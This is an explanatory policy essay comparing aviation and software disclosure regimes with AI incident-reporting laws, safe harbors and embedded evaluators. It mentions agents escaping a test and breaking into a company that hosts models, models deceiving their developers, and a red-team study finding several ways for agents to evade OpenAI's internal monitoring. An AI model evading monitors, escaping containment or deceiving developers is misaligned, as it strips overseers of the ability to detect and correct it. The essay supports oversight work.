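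By contrast, the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 controls on "intrusion software" made flaws harder to report. Governments had wanted to restrict the sale of spyware, but a researcher might now need an export license to send a foreign software maker the code that proves a flaw is real. The US proposed a strict version of the rule in 2015. That September, the legal complications led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security helped negotiate exemptions, but they didn't arrive until December 2017.

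This is the best precedent for the worry about AI, because a broad policy did discourage useful safety work. But the evidence is mostly one contest and many complaints, and nobody has shown that the total number of reported flaws fell. The sponsor was also afraid of breaking a bad rule that already existed, while an AI researcher who withholds a result for political reasons is afraid that publishing it will lead to a bad rule.

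### Where the comparisons fail

Anonymity is much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Finlayson and Ims saw a similar problem when they studied whether nuclear power could copy ASRS. Tens of thousands of flights took off every day, but the US had only 75 operating nuclear plants, each with the same staff from day to day. Frontier AI is also a small field, with only a handful of companies building the models. If NASA's analysts removed the names from a report that hundreds of agents had escaped a test and broken into a company that hosts AI models, anyone in the industry could still guess where it came from.

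The FAA also mostly punishes individual pilots, whereas the main penalties for an AI failure would fall on the company. An airline still has strong reasons to prevent crashes when the FAA forgives a pilot for misreading an instrument and admitting it, but an AI company forgiven for whatever it reports would lose much of its reason to be careful. Pilots also risk their own lives when they ignore a hazard, while an AI developer's mistakes may hurt only strangers.

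Other transport industries have struggled to copy the system. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined a version that NASA ran for them. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely and guard their technical details, would be more willing to join.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker can repair the flaw before the deadline. A programmer can often fix a software bug completely, but retraining a model may only make the bad behavior less likely. The same jailbreak may also work on competitors' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

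### What exists for AI

Companies that build frontier models now face several reporting rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines for the two states.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Who sees the reports | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials, with an exemption from public-records requests | First anonymized summary due in 2027 |
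| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | State officials | None yet |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can choose to sign | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national regulators | No public count known |

It is therefore too early to say whether any of these rules has made companies more candid. A low count in California's first summary would be hard to interpret, because SB 53 requires companies to report so little. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require a report only after someone has suffered harm. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53. Only the law's rule on models that deceive their developers applies without harm, and lawyers could argue about whether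 it covers the breach. SB 53 also treats each incident separately, which misses harms that are small in any one conversation but large across millions. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies track the rate of such harms and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has less protection under the law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an encrypted channel for anonymous tips.

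Outside testers depend mostly on developers' goodwill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to close their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a study by cutting off access. After the Fable 5 controls, Anthropic opened a program through which researchers can submit jailbreaks, but that is one company's policy, and the company can change it. A safe harbor also wouldn't have helped in June, because the government imposed controls on the product and nobody punished Amazon's researchers for their finding.

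The draft severity scale for jailbreaks deals with that problem more directly. It combines the four criteria in Anthropic's proposal into a score from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would also score 0 if other models could do the same.

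The scale rewards private reporting, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for how easily attackers could obtain it. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the score. Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft, and it isn't yet an agreed standard. The Commerce Department could send another letter regardless of the score.

### Evaluators inside the companies

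In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its own staff have. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) likens them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR employees' reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

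In an earlier exercise with such access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they started testing. OpenAI didn't have to volunteer that failure because outsiders were there to find it. But the companies invited these evaluators and could stop inviting them. Illinois will reduce this dependence on invitations for large frontier developers by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

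### Confidential or public?

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. ASRS and SB 53 differ on almost all of them.

| Choice | ASRS | SB 53 incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Individuals to NASA, which can't punish them | Mainly companies to the state |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
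| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Mostly harm that has already happened |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | NASA removes the name | The state knows the company but keeps the report confidential |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | Annual summary, and fines for failing to report |

Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely both hold companies accountable and encourage people to report, because the threat of a fine discourages reporting. The aviation record supports confidentiality for reports of near misses, which are far more common than disasters and which outsiders seldom see. There is a good case for requiring companies to report actual harm. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft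 complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

AI probably needs both kinds of reporting system, each run by a different body. A body with no power to punish could collect reports of near misses and failed tests from individual employees, remove the names and publish the lessons. A regulator could collect mandatory reports of real harm and of intrusions into other people's systems, and publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was too strong or too weak. SB 53 makes reports mandatory but keeps them confidential. Companies may be more frank with the state as a result, but nobody else can check what the state did with the information until the summaries appear, and perhaps not even then.

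The federal review framework for new models makes the mistake of keeping its rules secret. ASRS keeps reporters' identities secret, but anyone can look up what the FAA may do with a report and which conditions protect the sender. Under the federal framework, keeping a reporter's name confidential would do little to encourage candor while the rules stay secret.
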